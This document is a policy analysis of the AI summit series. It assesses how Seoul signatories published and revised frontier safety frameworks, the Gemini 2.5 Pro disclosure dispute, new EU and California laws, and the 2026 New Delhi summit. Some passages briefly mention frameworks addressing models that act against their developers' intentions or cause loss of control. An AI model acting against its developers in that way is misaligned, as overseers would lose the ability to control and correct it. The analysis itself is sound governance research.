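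The host's views are a better explanation, and they came first. Seven months before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Bouverot had co-chaired a national AI commission whose report called existential risks hypothetical. It also warned that France would have to convince other countries that it was not simply protecting its own AI companies. Macron used the event to attract investment, and the change of government in Washington made strong language on safety even less likely. *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit*, by the British consultancy Public First, similarly argues that wider forces limited what was possible in Paris. A French summit with 100 guests in the same month would probably not have produced risk thresholds either.

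The format made it easier for the host to sideline safety. With about 100 side events, the organisers could leave safety to those events and still say that the summit week had covered it. The Bletchley Park summit offered no such alternative. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, Ali Knott, a computer scientist from New Zealand who attended some of the events, asked how their content could "work its way into the agreements signed by the leaders". The organisers had created no route for this. Requiring each working group to present its proposals to ministers, and ministers to reply in writing, might have helped without shrinking the summit.

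The format deserves more credit for the wider membership. India co-chaired the governance group and helped prepare the summit, and governments that had not been at Bletchley Park could endorse the statement or help found Current AI. Even so, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits because of the lack of tangible results. India nevertheless announced at the end of the meeting that it would host the next one.

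## What signatories did after Seoul, 2025–2026

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had until the Paris summit opened, on 10 February 2025, to publish a safety framework. Twelve of the 20 had done so by about a month after the deadline. It has been much harder to establish whether they then followed their frameworks.

### Who published, and when

The best record is an index that METR maintains. It listed the same 12 companies with frameworks in March and December 2025, so no signatory had published a first framework in the nine months between.

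| First published | Companies | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver | 2 |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | 7 |
| Partial document only | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

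METR does not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's safety framework for on-device AI as a full framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists eight companies as having broken the commitment, presumably including these two. That is a fair reading of the commitment, which asked for a framework "focused on severe risks", but IBM and Samsung did at least publish something.

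More recent evidence covers only some of the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them signed in Seoul, and two of those seven, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework. The best count for late 2026 is therefore still 12, though a smaller company may since have published a framework with little notice.

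Mistral's absence is the most striking, because it is a French company and the deadline it missed fell at a summit in France. If the next summit pressures signatories by threatening to embarrass them, Mistral should have felt that pressure most.

### What the pledge added

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, as Ritchie and colleagues note. The pledge could have prompted the other nine, though Magic's is a doubtful case because the company published it in 2024 but joined the list of signatories only in February 2025. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates Naver's framework to 2024 as well, which was before the deadline.

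The other seven frameworks came out in early 2025, most of them in the first ten days of February. Signatories published two new frameworks in the eight months after Seoul, seven in the weeks around the deadline and none in the following nine months. This pattern is hard to explain without the deadline. AI models were improving throughout the period, and nothing else in early February 2025 gave companies in the United States, Canada and Abu Dhabi a reason to publish the same kind of document at the same time.

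The clustering is better evidence that the pledge affected when companies published frameworks than that it affected whether they did. Microsoft and Amazon might well have published later, when laws in Europe and California began to require something similar, so the pledge may have brought their publication forward by a year or so. Cohere, a much smaller Canadian company, might never have written a framework. A reasonable estimate is that the pledge produced or hastened seven or eight frameworks among 20 signatories.

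Companies that did not sign are a rough comparison group. All 12 frameworks in METR's index came from signatories, and Stelling and colleagues found none from Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had not signed. But companies that were willing to publish were also more likely to sign, so the difference overstates the effect of signing. Among Chinese companies there is no difference, because none of the three signatories had published a framework by December 2025 either. DeepSeek is also an imperfect comparison because it had signed similar commitments in China.

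The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks show a similar pattern. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments, and Alibaba's cloud division, which did not, both received a D−. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both received an F. The reviewers gave very little credit for signing without producing a framework document, and one dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

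### Grading the documents

The Seoul text set a deadline for publishing a framework and listed what a company's approach should include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the 12 published frameworks for nine elements. All 12 described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore put in writing the thresholds and promise to stop that were the core of the pledge.

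Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories and found that ten had left at least part of the promise unfulfilled. The best grade was Anthropic's B−. Six companies got an F, probably the six that had no full framework. If so, the other four that fell short, including Meta and xAI, had published documents that the group considered incomplete. xAI's was only a draft.

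In the most detailed study, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary provision. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

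Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. G42 came third, but the researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework.

A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, higher than any company's own score. For example, if one company scored 75% on audits and nothing on thresholds, and another did the reverse, each would average 37.5%, but a framework combining the better half of each would score 75%. Most signatories could have tripled their scores by adopting provisions that competitors had already published. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belonged to a company outside the leading group of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

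The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could adopt these fairly easily. In risk analysis, the combined best was only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet, which would make low scores more excusable there than in governance.

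The benchmark is far more demanding than the Seoul pledge, so an 18% score does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. Some of the detailed findings still bear on the pledge. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate in terms outsiders could verify, and most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause. All 12 scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

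*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* assessed 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, looking at conduct as well as policy documents. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched company publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

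The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The abstract gives an average score of 17% for this promise, while the main text gives 22.9%. The lower figure matches the individual scores. Eleven companies got zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two must have met one each, for a total of eight points out of 48, or about 17%.

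The White House study measured whether a company had done anything that met a fairly low standard, and some indicators were easy to satisfy. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, for example, partly because half of them made no such models and got the points automatically. The overall average of 53% therefore doesn't mean that companies took the White House pledges more seriously than the Seoul ones.

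### What a zero can mean

In the White House study, a zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies whose publications indicated a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its model weights. The other 15 would score zero on this indicator whether they had no such programme or ran one without disclosing it.

These two possibilities imply very different risks of theft, but company websites don't show which one is true. A company may have a good reason not to publish details of its security, since they could help an attacker. With one exception, the White House pledges didn't require companies to publish how they were carrying them out. The researchers argued that companies could probably reveal more than they had without weakening their security. No company met all three security indicators, but for each one,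 at least one company had published enough to meet it.

Assessments can also overstate what companies have done. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, so a company could score well by promising things it did not do. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing how a company built and tested a model. The Future of Life Institute records Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but the evidence is Anthropic's own answer to a survey.

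A company can breach the Seoul text simply by not disclosing information. Paragraph VII requires public reporting, with some exceptions, and paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved, or to say that they are not. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro became the main test of these clauses.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free. It was arguably the most capable model any company had released, and Google published no safety results with it. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, describes what happened next in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

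On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental. Six days later, Google told Fortune magazine that it had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had been involved. A model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

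On 2 July a British MP asked the technology secretary for his assessment of whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied five days later, and Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces her answer. She said that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in discussions with all major developers. She also welcomed Google's latest framework, but did not say whether the company had complied.

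At the end of August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The company denied this, saying that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent safety checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Both sides could point to the text, because the dispute turned on a few phrases that the drafters had left open.

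| Words of the pledge | Critics' reading | A defence open to Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess risks "before deploying that model" (I) | A model is deployed once the public can use it, so the results should have been ready on 25 March | Google did test before release, and this paragraph does not require it to publish the results |
| "Publicly report" on models | People need the report when they get the model | The text sets no date, and a report came within a month |
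| Explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved (VIII) | Google must say which governments and testers examined the model | A general statement about outside testers is enough |

PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I, and even that is debatable given the internal tests. The charge under paragraph VIII is much stronger, because Google had promised to explain the role of governments and then declined to answer when a reporter asked about a government's role. Google could still reply that the pledge set no deadline, and it did name the institute in August. If there was a breach, it lasted about five months and ended only after the lawmakers' letter.

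The letter asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible, publish evaluations on a set timetable, and name its outside testers. All three changes would have closed gaps in the Seoul wording.

Other companies benefited from similar gaps. Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many tests. Since the Seoul commitments covered only frontier models, a company could use this argument to exempt a model that millions of people use.

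### Early access for government testers

Google did not say in its statement whether the UK institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March or only afterwards. The lawmakers wanted exact testing dates because testers who find a dangerous capability before release can ask the company to fix it before the public has access. The British government could probably have supplied the dates, because the institute is part of the department that answered the question in Parliament.

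Some companies have made government access more formal. By the end of 2024, according to the White House study, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US institute examine their models directly. None of the other 14 companies had published evidence of sharing information with the government in this way. In June 2026 South Korea became the fourth country to form a security partnership with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan. IANS's *South Korea Joins OpenAI's AI Security Alliance as 4th Nation* (2026) describes plans to jointly develop evaluation methods and exchange technical information, but does not mention access before release.

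Outside testers who get access to a model before its public release may still get it late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". That period would matter too if the model could help the developer's own staff do harm, or could itself act against their wishes. The institute also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers.

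These arrangements come from agreements between a company and a government agency, and the public usually learns little about their terms. None of them depends on the Seoul text, which commits signatories only to explaining what outsiders do.

### How the frameworks changed

Companies have revised their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued one version in 2023, one in 2024, two in 2025 and five from February 2026 onwards. The Seoul commitments, as preserved in AGORA, allowed such changes as long as companies explained them publicly, "including their reasons".

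xAI's revision looks the worst. Its draft of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues also found that a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards had gone, and that a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" had become a statement that xAI "may" do so. The company may have had sound technical reasons for all this, but the researchers found no clear justification for the changes.

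The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers more risks than the second but is less exact. The company added sections on harmful manipulation and on models that act against their developers' intentions, but made the threshold for models that speed up AI research vaguer. The earlier version gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020–2024, which an outsider could at least try to estimate. The new one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of the three internal councils responsible for decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function".

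In February 2026, Anthropic made perhaps the most important change when it removed its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Unlike xAI, it published a long explanation, so it complied with the Seoul commitments' clause on revisions while weakening one of their central promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

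A serious argument for such conditions is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the public may face much the same danger, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has warned that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage against less cautious rivals.

But if each company sets its rule by reference to the others, everyone's standards can fall. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model that is up to 5% riskier than the other's latest. If they take turns releasing models at that limit, the tenth will be about 63% riskier than the model they started from, and neither company will have broken its rule. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments has no exception for what competitors do. A company could argue that the clause on revisions lets it add one. Under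 that reading, a signatory could abandon the strongest promise in the text as long as it explained why.

Not all recent revisions have weakened the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, and Meta with new provisions on losing control of AI. In the second version of its framework, Meta also promises to publish a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave, along with tests of whether the models follow it. Outsiders could check whether Meta publishes these documents.

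### From pledge to law

Since Seoul, legislators have made parts of the frameworks compulsory. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". These companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and those that sign it must give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework.

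| Question | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who? | 20 companies that volunteered | Companies whose models pose systemic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Will do what? | Publish a framework | Give officials a framework and a report on each model | Publish a framework and follow it |
| By when? | The Paris summit | Model reports by the time of release | In force since January 2026 |
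| Shown by what public evidence? | The framework | Not necessarily any, since officials receive the documents | The framework |
| Checked by whom? | Nobody | The AI Office | State authorities, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Both sets of rules also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the eight Seoul paragraphs do not. The EU code requires a report within two to 15 days, depending on severity. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a general limit of 72 hours.

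The EU rules would have resolved part of the Gemini dispute. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that the stricter duties cover. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk, explains that companies following the code must give the AI Office a model report before or at release. A company could not justify sending it three weeks late by calling the release experimental, unless officials accepted that excuse. But the report would go to the officials, so journalists and MPs might know no more than they did in April 2025.

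The European code is also stricter about thresholds than the Seoul text. It requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index took no public position. Mistral could therefore follow the code and give officials a framework without keeping its Seoul promise to publish one.

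The law now appears to influence what large companies write more than the summit does. The Future of Life Institute linked the latest round of fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework alongside its voluntary policy. METR (2025) drafted a template for companies, based mainly on the EU code, and added California's requirements in a revision that November. None of this work refers to a summit date.

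California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Because companies write their own frameworks, one that promises little and reserves discretion runs less risk of a fine than one that makes exact promises. Neither regime covers every signatory, and a Chinese or Emirati company that sells little in Europe or California may feel no pressure from either.

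The summit still deserves some credit for the laws, because legislators found it easier to require a document that a dozen companies had already published than one that companies could call impractical. But three of those documents existed before Seoul, and those three might have been enough for European officials. The pledge's clearest achievement remains the seven or eight frameworks it produced or hastened. For the largest developers, legal requirements to keep such documents and report on their models have now replaced the pledge.

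Governments still seek voluntary commitments from AI companies, but the newest ones come from outside the summit series. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it focuses on independent audits and stronger internal controls. In early December several of the same companies agreed to ten principles for developing AI responsibly, after two months of negotiations that began with a meeting hosted by King Charles in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a British conference foundation drafted the principles. Of the two agreements, the White House commitment comes closer to supplying what Seoul lacked, because an independent auditor could see evidence that a company keeps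 from the public.

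## New Delhi, 2026: a public exhibition joined to a leaders' meeting

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, kept the working groups and the broad agenda and added an exhibition open to anyone who registered. The summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. Political leaders and company executives met there on 19 February, during the exhibition.

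### How the parts fitted together

Seven working groups, which the organisers called chakras, prepared papers on skills, social inclusion, trusted AI, science, energy efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic growth. More than 100 countries engaged with them, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Before settling the themes, the government consulted more than 500 organisations and received over 600 responses from citizens through its MyGov website, according to The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on 'Democratizing AI'*. The public consultation before the Paris summit drew a similar number of proposals, but thousands more people voted on them.

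The organisers also invited groups anywhere in the world to hold affiliated events beforehand. Northeast Herald's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 attracts over 35,000 registrations* reports that they received more than 1,300 proposals and that over 500 events took place. The exhibition had ten themed pavilions and more than 300 exhibitors from India and over 30 other countries, according to NeGD's *AI Moves from Labs to Life*.

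| Part | When | Who could take part | What outsiders can consult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven working groups | Before the summit | More than 100 countries | Finished papers |
| Over 500 affiliated events | Before the summit | Up to each organiser | Organisers' own reports |
| Exhibition | 16–21 February | Anyone who registered | Accounts by visitors and the press |
| About 500 talks and panels | Throughout the week | Registered visitors, except on 19 February | Live streams |
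| Leaders' day | 19 February | Leaders, ministers, executives and other guests | Speeches and at least one plenary |

### Half a million visits

The official attendance figures of 500,000 and 600,000 almost certainly count visits, so a student who came on three days would count as three. On the second day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70,000 people had attended. Later that week he reported more than 300,000 registrations and nearly 250,000 visitors to the exhibition. By then the website had stopped taking registrations because the venue was full, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026).

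The number of different people who attended was probably closer to 300,000 than 500,000. The magazine Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) calls the 500,000 "footfalls", which normally means entries. If all 300,000 registered people came, that would be 1.7 visits each, or two each using the 600,000 reported by Digital India. The number of people could be higher if many others registered after the pause, or if organisers admitted people without registration on the extra public day, 21 February.

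The diplomatic meeting was much smaller. At the closing press conference, a foreign ministry official said that 20 world leaders, 45 ministerial delegations and 100 countries had attended, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). These figures are more comparable to attendance at Bletchley Park.

### What the public could watch and what it could change

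The newsletter NanoBits' *IndiaAI Impact Summit* (2026) counted 529 live streams on the summit's YouTube channel, with about 875,000 views in total. Sessions on AI governance made up 17% of the streams but drew only 10% of the views, and one session on Nepal had 32 views. Still, anyone could hear what hundreds of named speakers said, which is impossible for the roundtables at Bletchley Park.

The working groups' discussions are harder to follow. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list, has 12 finished documents, including the declaration, the company pledge and the groups' papers on subjects such as skills and energy-efficient AI, but no minutes or earlier drafts. A week before the summit, Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) reported that the group on trusted AI, co-chaired by Brazil and Japan, would deliver a "global governance framework for AI". The official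 list instead has a "Guidance Note on AI Governance". This could be the same document with a less ambitious title, or a version weakened after governments objected.

Officials had largely settled the declaration before the exhibition opened. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a "revised" draft, marked for restricted circulation, that EU delegations received on 10 February. Three days later they received the text that the European Commission was to endorse in New Delhi, the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The passages on sharing AI resources and on economic growth in the final version, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs, match the 10 February draft word for word.

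NDTV's *85 countries rally behind New Delhi Declaration* reported that the text was finalised in the leaders' sessions on 18 and 19 February, but there can't have been much left to finalise. The draft had a blank for the number of countries taking part. The final copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has no number there, only "participants from countries and international organizations".

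None of these versions names an author. India, as host, presumably did most of the drafting, and the word "revised" suggests that other governments had already commented at least once. On 20 February Vaishnaw spoke of a "huge consensus" on the declaration but declined to give details, and the organisers had still not published it by the following afternoon, according to the AFP report in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The summit streamed more than 500 sessions, and nearly all of them had ended before the declaration was released.

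The working groups had a clearer route into the declaration than their counterparts in Paris, where the governance group's mapping exercise was dropped from the final statement. The draft of 10 February mentions at least one product from each of the seven themes, though it mostly "take[s] note" of them. Governments that worked on a charter or a set of principles could therefore see it reach the leaders' text.

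The influence of the affiliated events is much harder to trace. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, predicted that insights from its 22 events would contribute to the leaders' declaration. Outsiders could test this only by comparing drafts from before and after those events, but the earliest known draft dates from after the last event.

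### Civil society and the leaders' day

Civil society groups had more opportunity to take part in New Delhi than at any earlier summit. The summit's organisers accredited their sessions and put some of them on the main programme. The Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre held one event that brought together more than 400 people. But on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were in the building, the summit's organisers did not let civil society in. Hickok and colleagues, who work for the two organisations that held the event, write that the terms of inclusion were granted to civil society, not negotiated with it.

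Security is a plausible reason for keeping the general public away from some 20 world leaders, but a weaker one for excluding every civil society group while admitting executives. The programme from the Prime Minister's Office included a roundtable that evening where executives and government leaders would discuss investment, research, supply chains and the use of AI. If the organisers could screen the heads of dozens of companies, they could also have screened a few campaigners and academics.

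At Bletchley Park, some academic and civil society groups joined roundtables with ministers. Far more took part in New Delhi, but they were not included in the session with the most powerful people. They may have met officials on other days. In CNTI's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an attendee found it encouraging to see policymakers, researchers, industry leaders and users networking in the same space.

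### A robot dog and the limits of inspection

An exhibition could make companies more accountable, because visitors, rivals and reporters can see their products and challenge what they say. But exhibitors choose what to show, rich ones may be able to buy a more prominent place, and the host usually wants its own industry to look good. The New Delhi event produced evidence for both views within three days.

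On 17 February a video spread online in which a representative of Galgotias University, a private Indian institution, showed the state broadcaster a robot dog called Orion and said the university's centre of excellence had developed it. Social media users quickly recognised it as the Unitree Go2, a commercially available Chinese robot. The university at first denied claiming to have built it. The next day the government told the university to leave, and the university apologised, blaming an "ill-informed" representative. The fact-checking site Alt News (2026) also found that a "drone soccer" product she had presented as the university's own work closely resembled a South Korean kit.

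This was a form of accountability, since an exhibitor made a false claim, had to explain it and lost its stand. However, the people who caught the claim seem mostly to have been watching online, so the television camera probably mattered more than letting the public in. The penalty also fell only on the university. The state broadcaster, the IT ministry and Vaishnaw had all promoted the robot dog, Vaishnaw in a post praising India's "sovereign models", and all three deleted what they had published.

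The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that misinformation "cannot be encouraged" but declined to say whether the university was right or wrong. He said the government just did not want the controversy. Avoiding controversy is a poor standard for an exhibition that is supposed to expose false claims, because a truthful complaint about an exhibitor also causes controversy.

The robot dog was also unusually easy to identify, because anyone who had seen the commercial version could recognise it. Visitors looking at a chatbot on a stand cannot tell whether its developer tested if it would help someone make bioweapons. According to Shaastra, AI is essentially software and rarely draws crowds, so most pavilions used attractions such as robots and holograms. Google built a simulated cricket pitch with an AI coach, which let visitors judge how well the coaching worked but not whether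 Google was following its safety framework.

Shaastra reported that the university's stand was larger than the combined space in the same hall for a research institute and four Indian Institutes of Technology, which are among the country's best engineering schools. It does not explain how the organisers allotted the space or whether the university paid more. Whatever the reason, visitors could not judge the quality of an exhibitor's work by the size of its stand.

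Alt News wrote that by the afternoon of 18 February the robot dog episode had overshadowed everything else at the summit, including the presence of world leaders. The EU's ambassadors were due to decide that same day how to approve the declaration, according to a Council of the European Union document. Even without the episode, reporters would have struggled to cover the negotiations, because the draft was restricted and the Indian government was not discussing its contents.

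The leaders' security disrupted the exhibition more directly. Exhibitors said staff cleared them out without warning around midday on the opening day because Modi was about to visit. The gates stayed shut until about 6 p.m., and one start-up founder found that someone had stolen his display devices, which police later recovered. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) also describes police closing whole roads for official convoys, which left speakers and journalists stranded. Vaishnaw apologised for the first day's problems (*Vaishnaw apologises for Day 1 chaos at India AI Impact Summit*, Voice&Data, 2026).

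Yoshua Bengio was among those stranded. He was due to discuss the *International AI Safety Report* at the Canadian embassy but had to address the audience over a blurry video link. He did appear at the summit's research symposium, whose stream drew 19,000 views. A host could avoid many of these problems by holding the exhibition and the leaders' meeting at different sites or on different days, though exhibitors would then lose their chance to meet the leaders.

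Opening the hall to the public also let in the government's opponents. Shirtless protesters demonstrated among the stands, and Vaishnaw accused the opposition Congress party of trying to disrupt the summit. He said the government had taken "immediate action against anybody who tried to demean" the work of start-ups and engineers. Any host would stop people from disrupting an exhibition, but his wording could also cover someone who merely calls a product a fake.

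### The case for scale and the trade-show complaint

Supporters argued that earlier summits had kept ordinary people out of decisions that would affect them. Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026) presents the extra public day as proof that the summit was "not a closed room conversation". Vaishnaw called it a summit for young people who wanted to make the best use of AI, and most visitors to the exhibition were reportedly under 30. In IANS's *Unlike thousands elsewhere, lakhs turned up for India AI Summit* (2026), a former IT minister contrasted the summit's attendance with the hundreds at Bletchley Park. The summit was also cheap for its size. The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* reports that the government spent 650 million rupees, or about $7 million.

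A large crowd shows that people are interested in AI, and visitors may have learned something useful, but attending gave them no say in the outcome. The organisers collected pledges to use AI responsibly from 250,946 people within 24 hours, setting a world record. When the organisers asked citizens about the agenda, they received about 600 responses.

The argument for a host from the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) is stronger and does not depend on the exhibition. Singh and colleagues argue that India showed such a country could set the terms of a major negotiation on technology and win broad support for them. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the AI safety field had historically done poorly at including the Global South in its discussions. Researchers planned to use the summit to launch an AI safety network for those countries.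 Another group launched Astra, a database of AI risks in India that covers problems such as caste bias and poor internet connections, which international lists tend to miss. A small meeting on frontier AI would probably have had no room for this work.

Critics thought commerce had dominated the summit. A journalist at the Indian outlet BOOM titled her account *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told BOOM that people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were absent from the official outcome. Abhishek Singh, who led India's national AI programme and helped organise the summit, told Transformer that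 one of its three goals was commercial, "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world".

The government's Press Information Bureau replied that the summit was "not a trade fair alone", and Abhishek Singh defended the agenda as "wide and comprehensive". When journalists asked Vaishnaw how non-binding promises would turn into action, he pointed to "real MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Trade fairs produce many of these preliminary agreements between companies or governments, so his answer partly conceded the critics' point.

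But the critics had also been too pessimistic. Transformer wrote that nobody expected anything like the concrete commitments of the first two summits. Thirteen companies then signed a pledge that included publishing data on how people use their AI systems, which Abhishek Singh had described a week earlier as a "work in progress". The exhibition evidently did not stop the organisers from negotiating with companies.

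### Looking for a link between the exhibition and the outcomes

There is no direct public evidence that the exhibition shaped the outcomes. The best evidence would be dated drafts showing that the wording changed after delegates had seen something on the stands. Working-group minutes or a negotiator's account that referred to an exhibit would also help. The known drafts of the declaration suggest that the exhibition did not shape it, because much of the text was in place six days before the exhibition opened. The company pledge grew out of an aim the organisers were already pursuing.

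The exhibition may have helped to attract signatories, because a national pavilion gives a government a commercial reason to send a minister, whom the hosts can then ask to sign. When Vaishnaw spoke on 20 February, more than 70 governments and organisations had signed the declaration, and he said ministers still in New Delhi were discussing it with his team. The total later reached about 90. Russia did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, but it had a pavilion in New Delhi and signed there. Its long friendship with India could explain both the pavilion and the signature, and Shaastra reports that China signed even though it sent no delegation, because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

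Even in investment, where an exhibition might be expected to have the most effect, at least one commitment announced at the summit predated the exhibition. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) records Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announcing a package that included a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian city of Vizag. The Press Information Bureau had listed that hub among Google's commitments on 8 February, eight days before the exhibition opened.

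## New Delhi's pledges and how they can be checked

The New Delhi summit produced a declaration by governments, two pledges by AI companies, a collection of voluntary charters and shared platforms, and announcements of more than $200 billion in investment. The table assesses each of these against the five questions for a checkable commitment.

| Outcome | Who? | Will do what? | By when? | Shown by what public evidence? | Checked by whom? |
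| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | About 90 countries and international organisations | "Work to foster shared understanding" | No date | None | Nobody |
| Company pledge on usage | 13 companies | Publish aggregated findings on how people use AI | The next summit, in June 2027 | The findings | Nobody, by published accounts |
| Company pledge on languages | The same 13 companies | Strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures | No separate date | Progress reports, if companies file them | Nobody, by published accounts |
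| Charters and platforms | 25 endorsers for the main charter; otherwise unclear | Promote access to AI; share tools and examples | No date in the declaration | The platforms, once online | Nobody named in the declaration |
| Investments | Named companies | Mostly build data centres | Between 2026 and 2035 | Buildings and company accounts | Nobody at the summit, though auditors check listed companies' accounts |

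### What governments agreed to do

The declaration requires almost nothing of the governments that endorsed it. In the final text, as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, they "recognize" something six times and "take note" of something six times. Taking note of a charter, for example, does not oblige a government to follow it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times.

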